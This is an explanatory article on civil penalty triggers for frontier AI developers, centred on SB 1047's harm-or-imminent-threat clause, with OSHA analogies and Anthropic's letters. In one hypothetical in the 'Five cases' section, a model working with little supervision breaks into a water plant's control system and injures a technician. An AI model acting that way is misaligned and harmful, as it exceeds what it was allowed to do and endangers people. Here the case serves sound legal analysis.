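# Limiting civil penalties for AI developers to actual harm or imminent threat

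## What a penalty trigger is

A civil penalty is money that a court orders someone to pay the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction and apart from any compensation to victims. Governments use civil penalties to enforce rules on workplace safety, pollution and securities trading, and since 2024 US state legislators have included them in bills on the most capable AI systems. Drafters of these bills must decide what the state has to prove before a court can fine a developer. They can require proof only that the developer broke a rule, or also that the breach hurt someone or was about to.

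A penalty trigger is the set of facts the state must prove to impose a civil penalty. Limiting penalties to actual harm or imminent threat makes the trigger late and hard to meet. Whether that limit is wise depends on what other legal tools can do before then.

### Penalties, damages, injunctions and crimes

Suppose a factory owner stacks pallets against a fire exit. A government agency can seek a civil penalty. It can also ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. Here, the order would be to move the pallets. A worker who is burned because she could not get out can sue for damages, which is money to compensate her for the injury. If the owner blocked the door deliberately and somebody died, a prosecutor may be able to bring criminal charges.

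| | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | The state, usually through an agency or an attorney general | A violation, plus whatever else the trigger requires | The state |
| Damages | The injured person | A wrong, an injury, and a causal link between them | The injured person |
| Injunction | The state, or a person under threat | Wrongful conduct and, usually, a threat of harm that money could not repair | Nobody |
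| Criminal punishment | A public prosecutor | Every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, often including intent | The state, if the sentence includes a fine |

Damages require an injury to compensate, but civil penalties can be imposed without one. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, could not fine an investment adviser for fraud without giving him a jury trial. The majority reasoned that the SEC's civil penalties "are designed to punish and deter, not to compensate". It noted that the SEC can levy them even when no investor has lost anything, and that it has no duty to pass the money on to victims.

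Workplace law works in much the same way. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the federal agency that inspects workplaces. Under section 17 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which appears in OSHA's *Penalties*, an employer's fine goes to the United States Treasury. The burned worker gets none of it. Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement* adds that the Act gives her no remedy of her own, even for a wilful violation, so her compensation has to come from other law.

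So a legislature that allows civil penalties only after harm occurs is adding a condition that naturally belongs to damages. There may be good reasons to add it, but civil penalties don't inherently require it.

Injunctions give the state a second way to act before anyone gets hurt, but they are not easy to obtain. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a California court can grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. An injunction also applies only to future conduct, so the owner who moves the pallets under a court order pays nothing for the months they stood there. "Pre-harm enforcement" covers both early fines and early injunctions, and a law can allow one while ruling out the other.

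### Four triggers and one fire exit

A noncompliance trigger allows a penalty for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone gets hurt. For example, under the federal rule on fire exits, *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), exit routes "must be free and unobstructed". An inspector who photographs pallets blocking an exit has most of the evidence she needs, and she does not have to predict a fire or wait for one.

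OSHA brings cases like this. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), the independent body that hears employers' challenges, recorded a proposed penalty of $96,542 for a plant in Teterboro. The alleged repeat violations were an obstructed aisle and fire extinguishers that employees could not readily reach. Safety and Health Magazine's *Supermarket employees ‘caged’ in locked building, OSHA alleges* describes a proposed $62,300 penalty for a supermarket that locked its night shift in. OSHA's area director defended those citations by pointing to the burns and smoke inhalation that workers would face in a fire.

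An **unreasonable risk** trigger requires the state to show that the owner's conduct made death or injury more likely than the law allows. A padlock on the only door of a crowded workshop full of solvents surely would qualify, while pallets across one of six doors in a brick warehouse with two employees might not. The inspector needs evidence about how many people work there, what could burn and how else they could leave, and the owner can dispute all of it. A legislature can also write this trigger so that it applies even when no specific rule is broken, which lets it cover dangers nobody thought to list.

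The nearest thing in section 17 is the "serious" violation, which requires a "substantial probability that death or serious physical harm could result". A violation is not serious if the employer did not know of it and could not have found it with reasonable diligence. A fine is mandatory for a serious violation and optional for a lesser one, though the maximum is the same for both.

Under an **imminent threat** trigger, the owner first risks a penalty when the wiring beside the pallets begins to smoke while the shift is still at work. He could have blocked the door for a year before that without risking one. How close the danger must be is a hard legal question.

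Under federal workplace law, OSHA must show imminent danger to get a fast injunction from a court, but not to fine anyone. OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* sets out section 13 of the Act, which lets a court step in when a danger could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. The judge can order the owner to fix the hazard and keep workers out of the area. If the court acts without first notifying the owner, its temporary order lasts no more than five days.

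**Realised harm.** The fire breaks out and three workers die. The state must prove both that they died and that the blocked exit caused their deaths. A worker overcome by smoke at her bench, far from any door, might have died even with the exit clear.

Under section 17, a death mainly affects criminal liability. A wilful violation that causes an employee's death is a crime, with up to six months in prison for a first conviction. The death does not raise the maximum civil fines. The fire exit example covers all four triggers, but none of the federal Act's civil fines requires a fire to have occurred.

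A case that meets a stricter trigger does not always meet the looser ones, because any penalty that depends on outcomes depends partly on luck. A freak fire in the brick warehouse could kill someone even though the owner had created very little risk by any sensible estimate, in which case the harm trigger would apply to him but the risk trigger would not.

Drafters often join the last two conditions, so that either actual harm or an imminent threat is enough. The combination is usually called a "harm trigger", and California legislators adopted this version for SB 1047.

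### How severe the harm, and how large the penalty

Two other decisions are easy to confuse with the choice of trigger.

Harm triggers can differ in how severe the harm must be. A harm trigger for fire exits could require any injury, a death, or fifty deaths. If it required fifty deaths, an owner whose three workers died would pay no civil penalty. A law can also use severity to define the duties it creates, as New York's RAISE Act does. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the act's definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur in a single incident and by one of several listed routes, such as help with a biological weapon. This severity threshold determines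 which dangers a company must plan for, not how many people must be harmed before the state can collect a fine.

The other decision is the size of the penalty. Either a noncompliance trigger or a harm trigger can carry a trivial fine or a ruinous one. The text of section 17 still caps the penalty for an ordinary violation at $7,000, but OSHA lists an inflation-adjusted maximum of $16,550 for 2026, or $165,514 if the violation is wilful or repeated. An owner who ignores a deadline to clear the exit can owe up to $16,550 for each further day. Within those limits, the Review Commission weighs the size of the business, the gravity of the violation, and the employer's good faith and record.

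Harm can also affect the size of a penalty without being required for one. The securities laws in *Jarkesy* have three tiers of penalties. Any violation can bring a penalty in the lowest tier, and fraud or recklessness can bring one in the middle tier. The highest tier applies when the fraud or recklessness also brought the defendant substantial gains, or caused others substantial losses or a "significant risk" of them.

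Keeping these choices separate makes arguments about AI bills easier to understand. Someone who objects that a fine would be crushing for a paperwork error is complaining about its size, and a lower cap would answer that complaint. But no cap will satisfy someone who thinks the state should not punish a company until its product endangers somebody, because that objection is to the trigger.

### Why AI makes the choice hard

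The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are the usual examples. Statutes identify these developers by the amount of computation used in training, by cost or by revenue. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and a developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

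Such a company often wrote the rule it might break. A safety protocol is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. (The term was "safety and security protocol" in SB 1047 and is "frontier AI framework" in California's later law, SB 53.) In New York the plan must cover, among other subjects, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, and protects the model's weights, the files that hold what the model has learned. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty clause of SB 53, makes a large developer liable to a civil penalty if it fails to follow its own framework.

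Suppose a developer promises in its protocol to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and then releases one without running the test. Under a noncompliance trigger, the attorney general could sue immediately. Under a risk trigger, she would need experts to testify about how much the untested release raised the odds of an attack, and they would have no record of past attacks to work from. Under an imminence trigger, she would need evidence that somebody was close to using the model to make such a pathogen. Under a realised-harm trigger, she would have to wait for an outbreak and then trace it back to the model.

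The comparison with fire is weaker here. Buildings burn often enough for regulators to learn which precautions save lives, such as keeping exits clear, but AI catastrophes would be rare and could be enormous. Suppose a company that skips the pathogen test has a one in a thousand chance each year of contributing to a disaster. After ten years, about 99 in every 100 such companies would have caused no disaster, so a penalty that requires actual harm would never have applied to them. The remaining company might owe more than its assets are worth.

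The rarity of disasters is a good argument for fining the breach itself, but it is also an argument against doing so. Without a record of disasters, nobody can be sure which steps in a safety protocol prevent them. Under a noncompliance trigger, the state could fine a company for skipping an uninformative test. It would also be relying on rules, partly written by the company itself, that nobody has yet had the experience to correct. A legislature has to choose between a trigger that the state can apply early, on weak evidence that the breach mattered, and one that it can apply with confidence only when most of the damage is done or imminent.

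American states have not settled on one penalty trigger. California's SB 1047 came first. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted the harm trigger in amendments in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Wiener's SB 53 became law in September 2025, ahead of New York's bill, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). It has been in force since January 2026 and imposes fines for noncompliance. New York enacted its RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

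## The penalty clause in California's SB 1047

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no court had to interpret its harm trigger for civil penalties. A few phrases in that trigger would have determined which breaches California could fine.

The trigger is in section 22606 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final text that both houses passed in August 2024. Section 22606 allowed the attorney general to sue over any violation of the bill's AI chapter. To collect the main civil penalty, though, she had to show that the violation did at least one of these things:

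- caused death or bodily harm to another person
- caused harm to property
- caused theft or misappropriation of property
- constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety"

### What the attorney general had to prove

The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty only if a developer had violated the bill; harm caused by its model was not enough. The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write, follow and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", roughly a catastrophe, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It also had to send the state a signed statement of compliance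 every year and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

The violation itself, not just the model, then had to cause the harm. If a developer reported a safety incident two days late and the same model wrecked a factory's machinery a month later, the late report would be a violation and the wrecked machinery would be harm to property. But the state could collect a penalty only if a punctual report would have led someone to prevent the damage. That link would usually be hard to prove for paperwork and disclosure duties.

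Cases in which a criminal uses the model are even harder. The bill's definition of critical harm covers harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model, while the penalty clause says only "causes". A developer could argue that legislators knew how to cover companies that merely enable someone else's crime and chose not to in the penalty clause. The attorney general could answer that many of the bill's duties exist to prevent misuse, so a misuser's choice can't excuse a company that ignored them. The attorney general's argument looks stronger, but the text doesn't settle the question.

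The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to apply a "but-for" test to critical harm, asking whether the criminal could have done the same damage without the developer's help. Calvin, whose employer backed the bill, described ordinary tort law similarly, saying that a developer is not responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. A court would probably have applied this test to the penalty clause too, but it would have had to ask whether the harm would have happened without the violation, rather than without the model. That is harder for the state to prove, because a model can be essential to an attack even if the safety test its developer skipped would not have stopped it.

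If the state relied on a threat to public safety, it had to show that the violation itself was the threat, but not that the violation had any consequences. Releasing a model that can design a pathogen might qualify, while failing to post a document online almost certainly would not. The bill defines fifteen terms, including "person" and "fine-tuning", but not "imminent", "cause" or "property". It is also unclear whether the start date of January 1, 2026 applies to the violation, the harm or only the threat.

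### How much a developer could owe

The cap on the penalty depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, not on the injury. The penalty could reach 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for any later violation.

| Cost of training compute | Cap for a first violation | Cap for a later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
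| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

A court could award less than the cap, though section 22606 listed no factors for choosing the amount. The cap was the same regardless of how many people a violation killed.

The cap is based only on the cost of computing power, not on salaries or data. That cost is calculated from the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training, so a company that trained on its own chips could not lower the cap by showing that it spent less. The developer's reasonable estimate of the cost determines whether a model is expensive enough for the bill to cover, but the penalty clause gives that estimate no special weight.

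The penalty cap is harder to calculate for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on additional data. Under the bill, a company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, and used enough computing power, became the developer of a new covered model. The text supports either basing the cap on the cost of fine-tuning alone or including the cost of the original training. If the fine-tuning cost just over $10 million and the original training cost $100 million, the maximum first penalty would be about $1 million under the first reading and about $11 million under the second.

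The clause also leaves unclear how to count violations. Suppose a company has weak security and ignores its own protocol, and both failures contribute to a theft. A court could treat this as one violation or two, and it could treat the second as a "subsequent" violation even though both came to light in the same case. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, counting a subsequent violation would raise the total cap from $100 million to $400 million.

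### Any harm, or only critical harm

The bill defines critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also includes mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model that acts with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Other harms of comparable gravity count as well. The definition excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

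Most of the bill's safety duties concern critical harm. A developer has to test for it, take reasonable care to prevent it, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it. But the penalty clause sets no minimum level of harm for a fine, so a broken wrist or a ruined server would be enough.

To fine a developer, the state therefore had to show both a violation and either actual harm or an imminent threat. Whether the developer had broken the law depended mostly on how it handled catastrophic risk, and no catastrophe had to occur. The harm could be of any size, so a developer that carelessly ignored a danger to thousands of people could owe a penalty because the same carelessness hurt one of them. But if a model killed a patient by recommending the wrong dose of a common drug, its developer would probably owe no penalty under SB 1047, because that mistake has little to do with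 the catastrophes the bill's duties addressed. The patient's family would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

A few duties cover more than critical harm. The cybersecurity duty, for example, requires protections suited to "the risks associated with the covered model" and does not mention critical harm.

Some summaries of the bill overstated the harm required for a penalty, and at least one left the requirement out. In one of the short versions in *Guide to SB 1047*, the AI blogger thezvi wrote that the attorney general could fine a developer if its violation caused or materially enabled *critical* harm. Later in the guide, he quoted the clause in full and correctly described its condition as actual harm or imminent risk. A supporters' page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, referred to "severe harm" to Californians, but it probably describes an earlier draft, because it has developers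 disclosing their precautions to the Department of Technology, which the final bill does not. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) gave the 10 and 30 percent figures for violations in general and omitted the harm condition, which would mean that noncompliance alone could trigger the penalties.

The pace of drafting probably contributed to these errors. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March 20 and August 22, 2024, and the harm limit was added only in the last weeks. The errors matter because one reading wrongly implies that the state must wait for mass casualties before it can fine anyone, while the other wrongly implies that it can fine a company for a missing document.

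### What escaped the limit

The harm condition applies only to the main penalty. Section 22606 lists the other remedies separately, and the state could seek several of them even if nobody was hurt.

| Remedy | Against whom | What the state needed besides a violation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main civil penalty | Chiefly developers | Actual harm or an imminent threat | 10 percent of training compute, then 30 percent |
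| Retaliation penalty | Employers that punish whistleblowers | A breach of the Labor Code as well | $10,000 per employee per violation |
| Cluster penalty | Operators of large computing clusters | Nothing | $50,000, then $100,000; $10 million for related violations |
| Auditor penalty | Auditors of developers | For most audit rules, intent or recklessness | Unclear for a first violation; $10 million for related violations |
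| Injunction | Anyone breaking the chapter | A threat of irreparable injury, under general California law | No payment |
| Damages | Anyone breaking the chapter | A loss to compensate | None stated |

Injunctions were the state's main way to act early against a developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a court could, for example, order a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk of critical harm before it continued selling the model. According to Calvin, the August amendments removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as possible orders. A judge might still have ordered a shutdown, since section 22606 also allowed any other relief the court thought appropriate. The attorney general could also ask for declaratory relief, a formal ruling on whether someone is breaking the law.

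The retaliation penalty came from existing employment law. Under the version in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employer owes up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the employee receives the money. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *RCI Penalty Assessment Final Statement of Reasons* explains that each violation will generally bring the maximum, though an employer may argue for less. SB 1047 borrowed this penalty without settling who would get it, because section 22606 also sends the penalties that the attorney general collects to a state enforcement fund. (The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gave a figure of $50,000 for whistleblower violations, which does not match the final text.)

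Cluster operators rent out computers that others use to train models. The bill required them to have procedures for identifying and keeping records of customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model. An operator with no procedure for keeping those customers' internet addresses could owe $50,000 even if every customer was harmless, while a developer that trained a covered model with no safety protocol would owe nothing until the violation hurt someone or became an imminent threat.

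The clause contains a drafting error about auditors. It singles out paragraph (6) of the audit rules, which mostly concerns the developer's duty to publish the audit report, but the ban on lying in the report is in paragraph (7). The error probably has no effect, because the clause separately covers auditors who intentionally or recklessly break the other audit rules, and knowingly lying is intentional. The cap on an auditor's penalty is also uncertain, because the $50,000 cap for a first violation refers only to the rules on clusters.

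### Damages and reasonable care

The penalty caps did not limit a developer's total liability. In addition to a penalty, Section 22606 let the attorney general recover monetary damages and, under the state's general law on punitive damages, further sums meant to punish the defendant. If a first violation by the developer of a $1 billion model caused $2 billion of losses, the penalty could not exceed $100 million, but the damages might reach the full $2 billion.

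The bill is less clear about whose losses the attorney general could claim. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the remedy as damages "to redress harms caused by violations", which suggests money for the victims. But section 22606 has no procedure for identifying or paying victims. It sends penalties to the enforcement fund and gives no instructions for damages. Victims could still have sued on their own, because the bill left other laws in place.

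Section 22606(b) deals with something else, which is how a court decides whether a developer took reasonable care. It lists four considerations:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

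All four are "relevant but not conclusive". A developer with an excellent protocol could still lose, and one that departed from its protocol for a good reason might persuade a court that it had been careful. The comparison with rivals' protocols could help a careless developer if its rivals were careless too, though a court could still find the whole industry negligent.

These factors matter only for duties that require reasonable care, such as the duty to install safeguards. Other duties, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours, have no reasonable-care standard. thezvi wrote in one summary that fines require a violation, a lack of reasonable care and harm, but the clause does not require a lack of reasonable care. If a late report led to an injury, the state could seek a penalty without proving that the developer was careless in any other way.

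### Five cases

Suppose a developer has trained a covered model using $1 billion worth of computing power.

A developer that wrote a safety protocol but never published it would violate an unconditional duty under SB 1047, and the attorney general could prove the violation by checking the company's website. She still could not collect a penalty, because the failure to publish would have harmed nobody and would not itself endanger the public. She could ask a court to declare that the developer was breaking the law. She would have more trouble getting an order to publish if the court required irreparable injury, because the bill also entitled her to read the unredacted protocol on request.

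Suppose instead that the company publishes its protocol but releases the model without the pathogen test it promised, and nothing goes wrong. The company has broken its duty to follow the protocol, and probably its duty to assess the model before release. A penalty would depend on whether the untested release amounts to an imminent threat. The attorney general would struggle to show that without the test results, because she wouldn't know what the model can do. Her case for an injunction is better than it was over the unpublished protocol, because the possible injury is mass death. But if a court ordered the company to run the test, the company would still pay no penalty for the delay.

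The theft of a model's weights is the most difficult case. If a company protects its servers poorly and an intruder copies the weights, the company has broken its cybersecurity duty. Causation should be fairly easy to prove, because that duty was meant to prevent such break-ins. The penalty then depends on whether copying the weights is "theft or misappropriation of property".

Several things suggest that it is. The bill's definition of a safety incident includes "theft" and "misappropriation" of model weights, and the penalty clause uses the same two words. According to Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a blog post by a trade-secret scholar, weights may be trade secrets and AI companies treat them that way. A section of California's Penal Code, reproduced by FindLaw, already treats some taking of trade secrets as theft. Prosecutors used that section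 against an engineer who printed confidential chip designs on his last day at work. Proskauer's *People v. Farell, 28 Cal. 4th 381 (2002)* (2002) describes his conviction as "theft of property other than money".

Civil courts are less predictable about intangible things. Federal judges applying California law ask whether the thing can be precisely defined, whether someone can control it exclusively, and whether the owner has a legitimate claim to do so. The Ninth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, found that cellular data can be precisely defined, partly because a data plan limits it and a network can measure it. In *Best Carpet Values, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2024), the same court applied this test and ruled against the plaintiffs, finding no property right in the copy of a website on a user's screen. Weights on a private server look more like the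 cellular data, because they are an exact list of numbers and the company can decide who has access to them.

However, the weights are a trade secret only if the company made reasonable efforts to keep them secret, and to prove the violation, the attorney general has to show that the company's security was *not* reasonable. The worse the security was, the more easily the company can reply that the weights were never a trade secret and so no trade secret was stolen. The attorney general can answer that the two standards differ. SB 1047 required protection suited to the model's risks, including from sophisticated and well-funded attackers, while Written Description reports that courts in trade-secret cases give great deference to passwords, contracts and similar measures. A company's security could therefore be good enough for the weights to count as a trade secret but still fall short of what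 SB 1047 required.

The clause does not require the stolen property to belong to someone other than the developer, and a court probably would have accepted a developer's own closely guarded weights as property and allowed the penalty. It would be strange to fine a company up to $100 million for a theft in which it was the victim, but the danger from stolen weights falls mainly on the public. If a court had not accepted the weights as property, the attorney general would have had to show that the theft led to some other harm, or that the security failure was an imminent threat, which might depend on who the thief was.

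In a simpler case, one person is injured. The company skips the safeguards against autonomous cyberattacks that its protocol requires. The model, working with little supervision, breaks into a water plant's control system, and a valve opens, scalding a technician. This is far from a critical harm, but the penalty cap is still $100 million, as it would be for a catastrophe. The state has to show that the missing safeguards would have prevented the accident. The company might also argue that its duty was to prevent catastrophes, so a single burn is outside the rule's purpose. That argument is weak here because the safeguards were meant to prevent events like an attack on a water plant. It would be stronger if the technician had tripped over a cable while running to restart the system.

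Finally, the company demotes an engineer because she told the attorney general that it had skipped a required test. Even if the model hurt no one, the company can owe up to $10,000 for the retaliation, and she can ask a court for a temporary order to protect her during the dispute. The result might change if she had warned about a dangerous model that broke no law. SB 1047 protected that warning too, but its retaliation penalty applied only where the retaliation would also violate the Labor Code, and section 1102.5 of that code covers reports of *unlawful* conduct. Unless she reasonably believed the company was breaking some rule, the state could not have used the $10,000 penalty and would have had to prove harm or an imminent threat.

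## How the harm limit entered SB 1047, and the arguments over it

Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have let California fine a developer for any violation, whether or not anyone got hurt. Amendments that month added the harm limit, six months after Senator Wiener introduced the bill and about two weeks before the final votes. An earlier version had contained almost the same condition, but it restricted court orders, not fines.

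### A condition that changed places

The California Legislature prints a summary with each draft of a bill. According to one from the first half of 2024, SB 1047 would "punish a violation of these provisions with a civil penalty".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in its analysis for a June 18 hearing that the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. (The final bill kept the percentages but applied them only to the cost of computing power.) The committee mentioned no harm requirement for fines, but it wrote that injunctions, damages and orders to delete or shut down a model were available only in response to "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Its phrasing leaves some doubt about whether that condition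 covered every kind of injunction, but on any natural reading it did not cover fines.

The June version of SB 1047 required developers to send their safety protocols to the state. If a developer didn't, the attorney general could have sought a fine immediately. But if the same developer was about to release a dangerous model, the attorney general might have had to wait until the threat was imminent before a court could order it to stop. Amendments had reversed this by the end of August. The attorney general could then seek an order before the threat was imminent, subject to the ordinary rules on injunctions, but had to wait for harm or an imminent threat before collecting the main fine.

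The June arrangement makes more sense given that the orders the bill then listed included deleting a model. Deletion destroys something that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and a legislature might well want proof of danger before a judge could order it. Without that concern, the arrangement would seem backwards as a way to stop dangerous releases, because an order can prevent a release and a fine mostly punishes one.

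Wiener agreed to change the enforcement provisions before any company's letter arrived in July. The committee recorded his commitment to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure them, and a CalMatters hearing transcript shows that he accepted the Privacy Committee's amendments. The Judiciary Committee took up the bill on July 2, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), and a new text followed the next day.

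The requirements in the July text are less certain. The summary in the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, which appears to be that version, refers to "unlawful acts" over which the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner could sue. The law firm Foley & Lardner described a version from about this time, and listed orders to modify, shut down or delete a model without mentioning any need for harm. The old condition on court orders may already have been removed, although a summary that short could have left it out. There is better evidence that fines did not require harm. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) complained to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred".

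The limit on fines therefore entered the bill between late July and mid-August. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, announced the limit in his overview of the August 15 amendments. The next printed text is dated August 19, according to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

The final penalty clause refers to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", the same words the Privacy Committee had used in June about court orders. The drafters probably reused a condition they already had, which would help explain why the clause set no minimum for the harm. A low threshold causes few problems when it only delays drastic orders, but in a penalty clause it means that one minor injury can allow a fine of $10 million or more.

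### Anthropic's case for deterrence

In its July letter, headed "Support if Amended", Anthropic agreed that AI companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should provide some. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The bill required a developer to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe and to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. The state could sue if it thought the protocol fell short.

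Anthropic argued against this because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. If the people who wrote the plan could not foresee how it would work, Anthropic reasoned, a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse. It might impose useless tests or lock the whole industry into poor practices.

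Anthropic proposed that the state instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Developers would then have a reason to discover which precautions worked, and could change them without waiting for new regulations. The state would not need a new agency to define good practice. Anthropic also hoped the approach would appeal to sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

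That last point is weak because the peril would also fall on everyone else, and a company that sincerely thinks a catastrophe is impossible won't spend much to avoid being sued over one.

Anthropic's argument that the state did not yet know enough to define good practice is much better, but it causes a problem for Anthropic's own proposal. Under that proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" in a way that materially contributed to it. A court would therefore have to decide what good practice had been. The court would at least know how one disaster had happened, and Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies published their protocols and learned from them. But if the disaster came early, there might be no settled practice to compare the protocol with, and the developer could say so in its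 defence.

Anthropic described its proposal as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify tort law, the law under which injured people sue for damages. California already makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. Anthropic wanted to settle whether a developer must also take care to stop other people from using its model to cause a catastrophe.

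Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse of their models and take reasonable measures against it. It argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, a court would not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent that use. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help.

### The enforcement Anthropic would have kept

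Anthropic did not ask California to wait for a catastrophe in every case. It would have let the state act before any harm in three situations:

- a company failed to develop, publish or implement a safety protocol
- a company made materially false statements about its protocol
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety

For most of this enforcement, an official could check whether a company has published a document and whether it does what it claims to do, without judging whether its protocol is any good. Anthropic objected to early enforcement mainly because the state would choose the content of the rules. That objection applies much less to punishing a company for breaking a rule it wrote for itself.

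The letter is not entirely consistent about that last case, though. In the summary, Anthropic limited early enforcement to "honesty and transparency", meaning that companies would have to publish a protocol and not misrepresent how well they followed it. In the detailed list of amendments, the state could also act against a company that failed to *implement* its protocol. If a company quietly stopped running its promised tests and made no statement about them, the state could act on that alone under the list, but would first have to find a misrepresentation under the summary. The list is probably the better guide because it sets out specific changes to the bill. In the list, Anthropic also asked for whistleblower protection to cover reports that a company was not complying with its protocol.

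### What the August amendments gave and withheld

California's legislators accepted much of the letter. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, the agency that Anthropic feared would write premature standards, and moved some of its powers to the existing Government Operations Agency. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken that care. They also removed the rules on uniform pricing and the references to perjury.

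On penalties, they did not enact what Anthropic had requested.

| Situation | Requested in July | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes no protocol and nobody is hurt | The state can act | No main penalty, though the state can seek a court order |
| The company ignores its own protocol and nobody is hurt | The state can act, according to the detailed list | No main penalty unless the violation is an imminent threat |
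| The company lies about its protocol and nobody is hurt | The state can act | No main penalty unless the violation is an imminent threat; other state laws may apply |
| The company writes a weak protocol and nobody is hurt | The state cannot act, short of an imminent catastrophe | No main penalty unless the violation is an imminent threat, though the state can seek a court order |
| A violation injures one person | No special enforcement | Main penalty available |
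| A catastrophe follows from a defect in the protocol | The developer is more likely to share liability | Main penalty and damages available if the defect amounts to a violation that caused the harm |

The final bill was more lenient than Anthropic's proposal towards a company that broke its promises without hurting anyone. Anthropic would have kept the state's power to punish a company just for failing to publish a protocol, but the legislators dropped the fine. The final bill was harsher when somebody did get hurt, because it covered any bodily harm or harm to property, while Anthropic wrote about catastrophes on the scale of the bill's critical harms. A company could reasonably have preferred either version, but one that expected to follow its own protocol and worried about an occasional accident would have had more to fear from the final bill.

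SB 1047 prohibited a developer from making false or materially misleading statements about its protocol, but only "in a manner that violates" the state's competition law or some other state law, so the ban covered only statements that were already illegal. If a lie hurt nobody, any fine would generally have had to come from that other law. The August amendments turned the annual certification, which executives were to sign under penalty of perjury, into a "statement of compliance", but Calvin wrote that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply to it.

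Anthropic's influence on the harm limit is uncertain. Its letter contains the most detailed argument for one, and the amendment came about three weeks later. But Wiener had promised in June to rework enforcement, and Calvin attributed the change to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement" without naming a stakeholder. The final clause also goes further than the letter's proposal in some respects and less far in others. Anthropic pushed the bill away from early penalties, but it didn't ask for the specific trigger for penalties that the bill adopted.

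### Anthropic's second letter

Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if legislators made all of its proposed changes, and they made perhaps half. In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain, and it did not ask Newsom to sign.

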